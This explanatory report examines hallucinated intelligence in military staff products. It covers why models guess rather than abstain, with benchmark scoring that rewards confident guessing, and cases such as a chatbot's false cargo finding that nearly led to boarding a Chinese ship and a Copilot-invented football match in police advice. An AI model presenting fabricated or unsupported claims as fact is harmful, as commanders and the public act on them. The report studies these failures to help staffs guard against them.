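# Hallucinated Intelligence in Military Planning Products

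## What hallucinated intelligence is and where staffs use language models

Hallucinated intelligence is false or unsupported information that a language model has written into a military staff product, where it looks like intelligence that collectors gathered and analysts checked. It can be a source that does not exist, an enemy battalion in the wrong town, or a remark that nobody made. Staff products are the estimates, summaries, orders, annexes and briefings that a military staff writes for its commander. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), which draws on CNN reporting of 18 September, describes how US forces came close to boarding a Chinese vessel because of a flawed intelligence report that an analyst had prepared with the help of AI.

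### How a language model writes, and what an agent adds

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. It splits a request into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each token that could follow. It picks one, usually one of the likelier ones, appends it, and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the answer is complete. Developers shape these probabilities in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns patterns from a very large body of text. In post-training, developers adjust it with examples and ratings so that it answers questions, follows instructions and, they hope, states fewer falsehoods.

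A language model produces a sentence such as "the 41st Tank Battalion reached Velna at 0400" (an invented unit and an invented town) by the same calculation whether or not anybody reported it. Headings, abbreviations and stock phrases are easier to get right than the town and the hour because they recur across thousands of documents. A false line therefore tends to be written in correct staff prose.

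An agent is a language model that works through several steps by itself, using tools such as search, databases and document editors, whereas a chatbot returns a paragraph for the user to read. An agent producing the morning summary might query a message database, open thirty reports, draft the text, put it into the command's template and save the file. Capt. Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, said that an agent his team built for the 2026 World Cup cut one reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. That figure measures only speed. Agents also add a risk, because each step takes the previous step's output as its input. If the model invents a unit name while summarising the ninth report, the drafting step receives that name in its notes, with nothing to distinguish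 it from the names that came from the reports.

### Why models guess

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. A model can instead abstain by answering that it does not know, or that the documents do not settle the question. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why models often fail to abstain and finds a cause in each stage of training. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI.

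In "Why Language Models Hallucinate", Adam Kalai and his colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each gave a wrong title for his doctoral thesis. These tests date from May 2025, and none of the models searched the web in the thesis test. A current product with search would probably find the thesis, but a web search would not show where an enemy battery was last night.

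The pretraining half of the argument compares writing a true statement with recognising one. Suppose somebody uses the model as a judge: it sees a half-and-half mix of true statements and random false ones, and it counts a statement as true if it assigns that statement a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

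Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err_judge is how often the model mislabels statements in the mix. |V| and |E| are the numbers of plausible true and false statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are out of line with the training data, which ordinary pretraining keeps small. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is close to zero. If the model cannot tell the right date from the wrong ones, err_judge approaches one half, and the bound on false output approaches 100%.

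*Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives a rule of thumb for arbitrary facts, meaning those that follow no pattern. After pretraining, a model's hallucination rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, at least about 20% of the model's answers about birthdays should be wrong. Facts that recur often seldom cause trouble, so a model should be more reliable on the calibre of a common tank's main gun than on the name of a particular brigade's deputy commander. Staffs routinely ask about deputy commanders, depots and grid references.

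Post-training should correct a model's tendency to hallucinate, but it does so only in part. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes this to how benchmarks are scored. Of the ten influential benchmarks it examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gives partial credit. When abstaining earns zero, a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right still earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing always scores better. Developers who tune their models to score well therefore tune them to guess, and to guess specifically, because a precise date can score where "sometime in autumn" cannot. In a staff product, the same tendency would put an eight-digit grid reference where an honest analyst would have written "north of the river, exact location unknown".

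Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state the penalty for a wrong answer. If the model is told to answer only when it is more than *t* confident, a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1−*t*) points. At *t* = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds 90%. Most commanders would choose something like that scale for the location of an enemy unit. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that systems that fetch documents before writing hallucinate less, but the incentive to guess returns whenever the search finds no clear answer.

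The argument rests on a proof and a survey of benchmarks. The paper does not test whether a model trained under the new scoring guesses less. Later work mostly supports the diagnosis. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same point about benchmarks and adds that the people who rate answers during post-training often prefer confident, fluent ones, so they may rate a plausible invention above an admission of ignorance.

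Researchers disagree about whether hallucination can be eliminated. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarizes a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only in the raw pretrained model, since a system that looks up a fixed list of answers, does arithmetic and otherwise returns "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Both can be right, because the proof concerns a model that has to be correct about everything, while the counterexample declines to answer nearly everything. The second position is more useful to a staff, because a staff can decide which questions its tools may leave unanswered.

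### Four kinds of error, and two that only look similar

Suppose a staff's file on Velna holds only three items. A drone report from 3 March records about twenty vehicles under trees south of the town. An intercepted call from the same day mentions a fuel delivery. A January entry in the order of battle, the record of an armed force's units with their strength, equipment, commanders and locations, places the 41st Tank Battalion in the Velna barracks.

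A model drafting from this file might write, "A resident reported on 2 March that the 9th Bridging Regiment had reached Velna." There was no resident or report, and the enemy has no such regiment. A hallucination that invents something outright is called a fabrication.

The model might also write, "Drone imagery of 3 March shows twenty tanks south of Velna." The cited report exists, but it counts vehicles without identifying them as tanks. This is an unsupported claim, meaning that the cited source is real but does not support the statement. It is harder to catch than the invented regiment because a reviewer who checks only that the source exists will miss it.

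"The enemy is refuelling at Velna for an attack within 48 hours" is a wrong inference from true reports. In this example, the vehicles and fuel are there, but the fuel comes every Tuesday. Human analysts make this mistake too, and no single document states or contradicts the claim. In the MeriTalk article on Army tools, Garrett Lee of the software company Broadcom described a hypothetical system with access to maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployments. Asked which units will struggle over the next 60 days, it could produce an assessment that none of those files contained. Lee was concerned about secrecy, but such an assessment is also hard to check, because a reviewer has no passage to compare it with and must redo the reasoning.

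The last example, "The 41st Tank Battalion is in barracks at Velna", was true in January but became false when the battalion left in February. The source exists and supports the statement, so a reader can detect the error only from the source's date.

Computer scientists more often divide hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which contradict the text the user supplied, and extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or the world. The fourfold division is more useful to a staff because each kind fails a different check: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, whether the reasoning holds, and whether the fact is still current.

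Many false claims in a draft do not come from the model. If the enemy parked inflatable decoys under those trees, the drone operator honestly reported what the camera showed, and a draft that repeats the report faithfully contains no hallucination. The remedy is better collection. If a clerk typed "14th" for "41st" in the order of battle, every draft will copy the typo until somebody corrects the database. Provenance, the recorded path of a claim from its first source to the product in which it appears, usually distinguishes these errors from hallucinations. The decoy report can be traced to a real sensor and the typo to a real database entry, but the 9th Bridging Regiment has no source.

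The separation is not perfect. Models also reproduce errors from their training text, as Kalai and colleagues note, so a falsehood an adversary planted online could appear in a draft years later with no trail back to its source.

### From raw report to order

Raw reporting is what collectors send in, such as a patrol's radio message, an intercepted call, a drone operator's note or a news item. Analysts compare the reports, judge how far to trust each one, and look up the units in the order of battle. The intelligence section then writes the intelligence estimate, a staff product that contains its judgment of the enemy's situation, capabilities and likely actions. Planners draw up courses of action, alternative ways to carry out the mission, and test each against the likely enemy actions in the estimate. The commander chooses one, and the staff turns it into an order that gives subordinate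 units their tasks. The intelligence usually goes in an annex to the order.

| Product | Who writes it | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw report | Patrols, sensor operators, interpreters, other collectors | Analysts, and the operations staff if it is urgent |
| Intelligence estimate | The intelligence section | The commander and the planners |
| Course of action | The planners, with the rest of the staff | The commander, who picks one |
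| Order | The operations and planning staff | Subordinate commanders and their units |

In the estimate, the bridging regiment is a sentence with a citation, and an analyst could try to open the source. In the briefing on courses of action, it is a symbol on a map and a reason to strike the crossing site first. In the order, it is a location and a time. The company commander who receives the order will rarely have the underlying report and may not have the clearance to read it. Words such as "probably" also become less common between the estimate and the order, because an order has to tell people what to do.

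### How widely armed forces use the tools

American policy pushes language models into every stage of this path. The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, set out its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* in a memorandum of 9 January. One of its seven lead projects, Agent Network, is to develop agents for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Another, GenAI.mil, is to give three million military and civilian personnel access to commercial models at all classification levels. Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to get new models to users within 30 days of their public release and to use usage and mission-impact figures to guide future funding. He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memorandum calls for benchmarks of model objectivity in a passage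 about ideological bias, but its unclassified text sets no procedure for checking what a model writes into a staff product.

By the Pentagon's estimate, about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI before GenAI.mil opened in December 2025. On 9 February 2026 the department announced that the platform had more than one million unique users, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*. By the end of June it had 1.7 million users, who had built more than 100,000 custom agents, Edwards (2026) reported in *Cameron Stanley*. On 22 September James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, gave the same user total and said about half a million people use the tools nearly every day, Harper (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*.

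One day later, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, put weekly use at up to 2 million people, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. The headline of Graham (2026), *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, puts it above 2 million. These figures conflict with Mazol's total of 1.7 million, since a week's users cannot outnumber everyone who has ever used the platform. Mazol's total was already nearly three months old, so it was probably out of date, though Stanley may have been counting something looser than individual people. By either figure, more than half the workforce has used the platform.

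None of these counts distinguishes a soldier who wanted help with a memo from an analyst who drafted an estimate. In early 2026, users praised the platform mainly for help with memos, slides and award packages, while some officials already worried about hallucinations, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*. The intended uses have since moved closer to planning. ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* reports that the department added ChatGPT Mil at the end of August for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration, on a network for controlled but unclassified information. Mazol said the most advanced models would also go onto the secret and top-secret networks, where much of the work on intelligence estimates happens.

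GenAI.mil is only one of the systems in use. Harper reported on 22 September that more than 100,000 personnel use the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's platform for combining battlefield data and supporting targeting. Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* reports that intelligence experts told CNN that different parts of the US government use different tools under different orders, with no common standard for verifying the output.

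Much less information is public about staffs' use of language models outside the United States. NATO announced in April 2025 that it had bought a version of Maven for Allied Command Operations, the command that runs its military operations. It said the system's functions included language models but gave no number of users. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers with ties to China's People's Liberation Army had adapted Llama, Meta's openly available model, for military intelligence and question answering. This is evidence of research, but not evidence that any Chinese staff drafts with such a tool.

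## Two false intelligence reports and how far they travelled

The public knows about the near-boarding of a Chinese ship from a single CNN story, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published on 18 September. Other news accounts are based on it. The events took place in the spring of 2026, while the United States was at war with Iran. Washington had vowed not to let Iran have nuclear weapons, so commanders had strong reason to act on a report of weapons components aboard a ship in the Middle East.

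### From a cargo list to aircraft in the air

The error began when an analyst asked a chatbot about the ship's manifest, or cargo list. US Special Operations Command Pacific, the Hawaii headquarters for American special forces in that region, had produced intelligence reporting about the manifest. Hindustan Times, relaying CNN's story, reports that the chatbot combined open-source intelligence, which anyone can obtain, with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic emissions) from government holdings. The chatbot answered that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

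The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. This step probably did as much harm as the chatbot's mistake, though most coverage gives it less attention. The finding was plainly a chatbot's answer in the chat window, but the standard layout made it look like the work of analysts. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* points out that military decision-makers are used to treating such documents as reliable.

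The report circulated across the military, which began planning to intercept the ship. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), which reprints several paragraphs of the CNN article, describes armed personnel preparing to board and military planes already in the air. Just before the operation was due to start, officials looked more closely at the report and found that the analyst had produced it with the help of AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the material on board. They called off the operation.

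Since officials learned about the AI only at that stage, either the report did not disclose it or the people acting on the report missed the disclosure. According to TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*, it is also unclear what checks anyone made before the report reached the people preparing the operation, and whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had introduced an error. If the command sent the report out without a second reader, it would need to add one, but if a second reader approved the report, it would need to change what that reader does, which is harder.

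### What the account rests on

CNN's article relies on four unnamed people familiar with the episode, all of whom described plans to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of those two and a third source said planes were in the air. The best-known line, that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war", comes from only one source.

According to Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino*, the ship's name and the exact date are not public, and CNN could not identify the AI model. CNN also could not establish what the ship was actually carrying, and did not report its destination. The destination matters because a careful human analyst would also have found a shipment of industrial parts to an Iranian port suspicious, but not the same parts bound for a car factory in another country.

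At least a dozen outlets retold the story, but they all cite CNN, so their coverage adds no confirmation. Counting such repetitions as separate reports is a mistake analysts call circular reporting, and a language model summarising many news articles can easily make it.

Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific responded to CNN, and Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP, whose account The Straits Times carried. An unnamed defence official did reply to The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*. The official said that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged operational planning, and that it remains committed to "the rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs". A department with that policy would give the same answer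 whether the story was true, exaggerated or wrong, so the reply is almost no evidence either way.

Perfil notes that there is not enough public information to tell whether a boarding would have led to war. An older case gives some reason to doubt it. In 1993 the United States accused the Chinese container ship *Yinhe* of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched the ship in a Saudi port and did not find them. The mistake, which involved no chatbot, angered China but did not lead to fighting. The comparison is limited because China agreed to the 1993 inspection, whereas the boarding in 2026 would have put armed Americans on a Chinese ship in the middle of a war.

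### Where the retellings differ

The accounts disagree about where the analyst worked. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) places the analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific. Ynetnews places the analyst at the parent headquarters, Special Operations Command, and attributes only the underlying reporting to the Pacific command. CNN's phrase, as Slashdot reprints it, is "a special operations command analyst" in lower case, which could mean either headquarters or another one below the parent command.

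Identifying which review failed depends on where the analyst worked. If the analyst worked for the Pacific command, the headquarters that supplied the reporting on the manifest also published the false conclusion, and its staff could have compared the two. If the analyst worked elsewhere, they were relying on another headquarters' reporting, and the people who knew the manifest best may never have seen the draft. In either case, the ship was in Central Command's area, so the forces that would have acted on the report were probably some distance from its author.

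Outlets also disagree about how the secret material got into the chatbot. Hindustan Times and most others write that the chatbot itself combined the open sources with the intercepts. According to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the analyst fed it the combined material. If the first version is right, the tool could reach classified databases, which an ordinary commercial chatbot cannot do. If the second is right, the analyst may have typed secret intelligence into a commercial product, which would make the episode a security breach as well as an analytical failure.

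CNN could not determine whether the tool was a commercial or a government product. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* raises the possibility that it was GenAI.mil, but gives no evidence that it was. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* notes that the Pentagon's recent agreements with suppliers leave several other candidates. The distinction may matter little for accuracy, since a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". It would matter more to an investigator, because a government system is more likely to have logged the analyst's prompts and the tool's responses.

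Some claims also became stronger as outlets repeated them. The Indian Express and TechRadar attribute "entirely false" and "almost started a war" to two different people, but the CNN text reprinted by Slashdot attributes both phrases to the same source. This made one person's opinion look like agreement between two. CNN's "components of a nuclear weapons program" became "nuclear arms" in TechRadar's headline, and Engadget opens by saying the military nearly attacked the ship, while CNN says it was preparing to board. A military staff's own wording can become stronger in the same way between the estimate and the order.

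### Fabrication or wrong inference

Several outlets treated the false cargo as an invention. TechRadar's summary, for example, says the chatbot "invented entirely false cargo details". CNN's wording is milder, saying that the chatbot "inaccurately identified the material the ship was carrying". This implies that the ship was carrying some real material and the chatbot was wrong about what it was or what it was for.

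Manifests describe goods in a few commercial words. Vacuum pumps, high-strength aluminium tubes and frequency converters have ordinary industrial uses, but they can also be used in the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Suppose the manifest listed vacuum pumps and an intercepted call mentioned a customer in Iran. A model asked what the cargo might be could combine the two and wrongly answer that the ship was carrying components for a weapons programme, even though both sources were real and accurately reported.

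The public facts fit other explanations. The chatbot may have added an item that the manifest did not list, which would be a fabrication. It may have based its claim on a real intercept that does not mention the cargo, which would make the claim unsupported. If the manifest was from an earlier voyage, the chatbot may have repeated outdated information.

CNN described a chatbot that combined real reporting and reached a conclusion, which suggests that the error was a wrong inference. The way officials found the error is slight evidence against that. According to Perfil, they went back to the original data at short notice, with planes already flying, and found inconsistencies in how the report identified the cargo. Errors found that quickly are often ones a reader can see by comparing the claim with the document. A wrong inference is still slightly more likely, but the evidence is a journalist's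 paraphrase of people who may never have seen the chat.

The distinction affects which check would have worked. A reviewer who opened the manifest would have caught a fabricated item within minutes. If the pumps were listed, the same reviewer might have felt reassured. Catching the mistake would then have taken somebody who knew what else such pumps are for and asked whether the intercept really concerned this shipment.

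### The senators' request for an inquiry

By 20 September the Democratic senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons had asked for investigations. They are their party's senior members on the intelligence committee, the armed services committee and the defence spending subcommittee respectively. According to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, they wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, asking them to give inspectors general, the watchdogs inside government departments, unrestricted access to examine the reported incidents. They also called for greater public disclosure of the watchdogs' findings. The request extends to any similar cases that have not become public, according to *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026) by the Azerbaijani news agency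 Report.

The letter does not corroborate CNN, because the senators cited public reports. They wrote that Special Operations Command Pacific had disseminated a "potential AI-hallucination", so they too chose one of the competing versions of where the false report came from. A letter from members of the minority party also does not open an inquiry by itself. An inspector general with full access could settle most of what remains unknown, starting with the manifest and the chat record.

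The senators paired the ship with a second incident, an American strike in Minab, Iran, in which an AI targeting platform reportedly relied on outdated geographical data. Report describes it as a February strike on a school that killed nearly 200 children and adults, and cites earlier CNN reporting that the American command had ignored a warning that the intelligence was badly out of date. If that is right, the failure at Minab came from a real record that had once been correct, not from a hallucination, and people had the chance to stop using it. The senators wrote of spurious outputs "based on outdated input data or outright hallucination", but these two failures need different remedies. Dating every record and refusing old ones would help prevent another strike like Minab, but would not stop a chatbot from misreading a current manifest.

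In the same letter, the senators wrote that tradecraft standards should ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No review procedure can guarantee that, just as none has ever kept human errors out of every report. A command could more realistically promise that a named person has checked each claim that might trigger an operation against its source. The senators also criticised the administration for treating governance as an obstacle to speed and for revoking National Security Memorandum 25, the Biden administration's 2024 directive on AI in national security.

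Nobody has published a figure for how often such errors occur. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* reports that one source told CNN that AI hallucinations had turned up elsewhere in the intelligence community. Several sources said that younger analysts were more inclined to trust the tools without enough scrutiny, and some officials said that the technology was pressuring analysts to produce intelligence faster. These are impressions from people worried enough to talk to reporters, but they make it unlikely that the ship was the only case.

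### The football match that never took place

A British police case has much firmer evidence behind it, because the force admitted the error in writing to Parliament. In October 2025 Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, through which the city council, the police and others plan for the safety of large events, decided that no visiting supporters should attend Aston Villa's home football match against the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November. West Midlands Police, the city's force, classed the match as high risk. The intelligence that the police gave the group referred to an earlier match between Maccabi and the London club West Ham United that never took place.

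The force gave three explanations in about six weeks. In December, Chief Constable Craig Guildford denied that his officers had used AI and blamed material collected from social media. On 6 January 2026 he told the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee that the match had come from a Google search. On 12 January he wrote to the committee to correct himself, saying he had learned the previous Friday that the false result came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

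Two days after that letter, Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, whose inspectorate examines police forces in England and Wales, gave the home secretary his findings on the force's advice. He found that confirmation bias had shaped the advice, and that the force had looked for evidence to support a ban instead of basing its decision on the evidence. He also found other inaccuracies, including claims about the violence around Maccabi's match in Amsterdam in November 2024. The home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told the Commons the same day that she no longer had confidence in Guildford, who announced his retirement on 16 January.

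This was clearly a fabrication, whereas the ship case remains in doubt. How much the invented match influenced the ban is harder to judge. The police had other grounds, above all Amsterdam, though officers had overstated some of those too. The advisory group would quite possibly have made the same decision without the West Ham match. The inspectorate's finding of bias helps explain how the false line got through. Officers who expect trouble are likely to ask for examples of it, and a model that tends to guess instead of abstaining can invent one, which officers who already believe the conclusion have little reason to check.

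### The two cases side by side

| | Chinese ship, spring 2026 | Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters, autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the claim arose | A chatbot's answer about a manifest, drawing on open sources and intercepts | A Copilot result that officers put into police intelligence |
| Kind of error | Probably a wrong inference, possibly a fabrication | Fabrication |
| What gave it authority | The standard report format, which the analyst also used AI to produce, and the apparent backing of secret intercepts | The police force's name and the genuine incidents listed alongside it |
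| Who could have checked it | The analyst, and any reviewer or recipient with access to the manifest and the intercepts | Anyone with a public list of past matches, or a telephone call to West Ham |
| What exposed it | Officials' second look at the report just before the boarding | Questions from outside the force, followed by its own search for the origin |
| How far it got | Armed personnel preparing to board and planes in the air | A ban on visiting supporters, then mistaken evidence to Parliament |
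| Quality of the evidence | Unnamed sources, through one news organisation | The chief constable's letter and the inspectorate's findings |

The police claim was far easier to check, yet it survived much longer. Any football supporter could have disproved it, but it was still in the advice when the advisory group made its decision, and the force did not trace it to Copilot until January. Checking the claim about the ship's cargo required security clearances, and officials who had them found the mistake before anybody boarded. One plausible reason is that those officials were about to send armed people onto a foreign ship, so they had a strong motive to reread the report. For the advisory group, an old match in London was background. If so, staffs should worry most about false claims in supporting paragraphs, which nobody expects to act on directly but which still make the main judgment look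 better founded.

This comparison is biased because both cases came to light. A false cargo that matched what the commander expected, or an invented incident in a file that no member of Parliament asked about, would leave no record to compare.

The police force's chief constable also gave Parliament two wrong accounts of where one sentence in the document had come from before he found the right one, and he wrote that he had believed them. A note beside the sentence, recording the tool that produced it and the date, would have shown him that it came from Copilot. An officer reading the draft in October would also have seen from the note that nobody had yet looked up the match.

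## Deciding which staff products a model may draft

The cargo report and the police intelligence went wrong in different ways, but in both cases somebody put a model's answer into a document whose readers would act on it. A staff can prevent some of these errors by deciding in advance which documents a model may draft, which it may only tidy up, and which it should not be used for. Blanket rules work badly because people tend to ignore a ban when everyone has a chatbot at their desk, and a general permission applies the same rule to a parking memo and a file that proposes an airstrike.

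### Five questions about a product

Whether a model may draft a staff product should depend first on how many of the product's claims concern obscure things. Models guess most often about rarely mentioned facts, so a page of village names and battalion commanders gives a model more chances to guess than a page on how the enemy's army usually crosses rivers. The decision should also depend on how many steps separate the product from the original reports. A digest of this morning's patrol messages is one step away. A briefing slide may condense an estimate that itself condensed a summary, and every rewriting can change a fact or lose the reference to its source.

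Whether a false line is caught depends largely on the reader, so it matters how easily that person can check a claim. Opening a linked photograph takes a minute, but a symbol on a map usually carries no source, and no document can settle whether a prediction is right. It also matters how soon someone will act, because readers have only the time between release and action to catch a mistake. The officials who stopped the boarding had nearly run out of that time. The last consideration is the harm a false line could do, such as a wasted drone flight or a strike on the wrong building.

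### Eight products compared

A target nomination file proposes a target for attack and gathers the evidence for it. A map overlay is a layer of symbols placed over a map. A collection plan assigns patrols, drones and other sensors to the questions the commander needs answered. A translated-document digest condenses foreign-language papers into short notes. The rows below run roughly from the most exposed product to the least. The entries describe a typical headquarters, so a staff should redo them for its own.

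| Product | Obscure claims | Distance from reports | Checking a claim | Time to action | Cost of a false line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target nomination file | Many: coordinates, a building's use | Several steps | Hard: needs imagery and clearances | Hours to days | Deaths, possibly escalation |
| Map overlay | Nearly every symbol | Several steps | Hard: symbols carry no source | Hours | Fire or movement in the wrong place |
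| Enemy courses of action | Some | Far: mostly inference | Very hard: no document holds the answer | Days | A plan built against the wrong threat |
| Order of battle | Nearly every entry | One or two steps | Slow: entry by entry | Weeks, though other products copy it at once | The same error in every later product |
| Commander's briefing | Few | Farthest | Easy against the estimate, hard against the reports | Minutes to hours | A wrong decision |
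| Daily intelligence summary | Many | One step | Quick if each line names its report | The same day | A misdirected patrol |
| Collection plan | Some: places to watch | Several steps | The sensor does it | Hours to days | A wasted flight, something missed elsewhere |
| Translated-document digest | Many: foreign names | One step | Needs a linguist and the original | Days | Usually a false lead |

Letting a model draft the order of battle is riskier than the product's slow pace suggests. Nobody launches an attack straight from it, but analysts look up units there for every estimate and overlay, so one invented regiment can reappear for months, seemingly backed by an official record. The commander's briefing contains few obscure facts, and although the commander may act on it within the hour, a staff can protect it with a simple rule. The model may shorten and arrange material, but it may not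 add any claim that is missing from the approved estimate. An officer can enforce this by comparing the briefing with the estimate.

Collection plans tolerate error better than most staff products because carrying them out exposes the mistakes. If a model writes the nonexistent 9th Bridging Regiment into the plan for Velna, a drone watches an empty riverbank for an afternoon. The headquarters loses whatever the drone would have seen elsewhere, which is a small loss if it has ten drones and a serious one if it has only one.

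### A worked score

Numerical ratings make these comparisons easier to debate. The illustrative scheme below, which is not doctrine, rates a product from 1 (least exposed) to 5 (most exposed) on each question. The example is the daily intelligence summary of the headquarters that watches Velna.

| Question | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Obscure claims | 4 | Most lines name a unit, a farm track or a village |
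| Distance from reports | 2 | The model drafts directly from the day's messages |
| Checking a claim | 3 | Headquarters staff can open the report, but a company in the field cannot |
| Time to action | 3 | Patrols leave that evening |
| Cost of a false line | 3 | A patrol walks into a place it thought empty |

The summary scores 15 out of 25. Suppose the staff lets a model draft any product that scores 10 or less, with one ordinary reading. From 11 to 17, the model may draft only from documents the staff supplies, and a named person checks each line against the report it came from. At 18 or above, people write the product, and the model may help with searching and proofreading. The summary falls in the middle band.

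Small changes in how the staff uses the model can change the score. If the model also draws on yesterday's summary, distance rises from 2 to 4 and the total to 17, because the model can treat an error in Monday's summary as a source on Tuesday. If the summary gains a paragraph proposing targets, that paragraph scores 4 for time and 5 for cost, which brings its total to 18. The staff would do better to have a person write that paragraph than to ban the model from the whole summary.

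If the staff only adds the scores, a product that rates 5 for cost and 1 on everything else totals 9 and lands in the most permissive band, even though one false line could kill people. The staff therefore needs a rule that a 5 for cost sends the product to the most restrictive band whatever the total. The cut-offs between bands are arbitrary, and nobody has tested whether products with higher scores contain more surviving errors.

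### War games with Donovan

The US Army War College has tried a language-model assistant for planning. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, describe a week-long operational war game, held at the secret level in late May 2025, in which players used Scale AI's Donovan system. When they asked for movement times, Donovan produced a guess from its database instead of calculating an answer. It also could not reason reliably about geography, which made its movement tables (the schedules of which unit uses which road, and when) even worse. It lost information from earlier rounds unless the users deliberately managed its memory.

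A convoy covering 180 kilometres at 30 kilometres an hour needs six hours. A model that writes "about four hours" because that figure looks normal in a movement table has hallucinated, even though every unit and road in the table exists. A reviewer would catch the error by redoing the sum, but only if they suspected the model had not done it.

This defect is fairly easy to repair, because a system can use a calculator for the arithmetic and mapping software for the route, as many current agents do. Donovan did not improve during the period that Wilcox and Pfaff describe because the programme that paid for its licences could not pay for further development. In July 2025 Donovan was also running on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, so the war games are poor evidence of what a 2026 system gets wrong, though they are better evidence of how officers behave when a system is wrong.

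*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) recounts a game set in the Pacific that a team in the college's Theater Army Staff Course played on 18 July 2025. The instructors had discouraged the team from using Donovan at the outset because of what they had seen in earlier games, but the team asked it for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The team noticed this thirty minutes into play, but one member still deferred to the system, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team was slow to change course and nearly lost the game as a result.

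The flaw in that plan was an omission, which a check of names and citations would not have caught. A similar gap appeared on 1 July, when Army strategists in training wrote American policy responses to a Chinese cyberattack. Neither the students nor Donovan brought up Taiwan, which the scenario did not mention. Wilcox and Metcalf, who call their evidence anecdotal, take this as a sign that models cannot reason beyond the patterns they have learned. But the students missed Taiwan too, which fits the simpler explanation that they and the model worked from the same incomplete brief.

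### What the Air Force measured

In 2025, the US Air Force ran experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) to test tools that help crews plan air operations. After the first experiment, the service claimed that AI had made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

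DASH 2, in the summer of 2025, dealt with choosing a weapon for a given target. Six company teams and one Air Force team watched crews work without help, then had two weeks to build tools for them. The organisers compared crews with and without the tools on speed, quantity and quality. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the service's own account, that the tools answered in under ten seconds and were about as accurate as people. Two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. One tool's recommendations were 70% valid, and a single adjustment to its algorithm would have raised that above 90%.

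Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the project, was more cautious. He told reporters that the tools wrote ten courses of action in about eight seconds while people took 16 minutes to write three, but that some of the machine's plans were not viable. His example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a weapon with an infrared sensor chosen for a day of cloud and bad weather. The weapon and the target both exist, so a reader would miss the problem without knowing how the sensor behaves in cloud. Claude's caution is consistent with Henley's claim of equal accuracy if the crews made about as many mistakes as the tools.

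Planning methods that are equally accurate can require different amounts of review. A tool that produces 6,000 solutions to 20 problems in an hour gives a reviewer 300 to read for each problem. At one minute apiece, reading them all would take 100 hours. Nobody would do that, so in practice the tool's own ranking would determine which plans a person saw.

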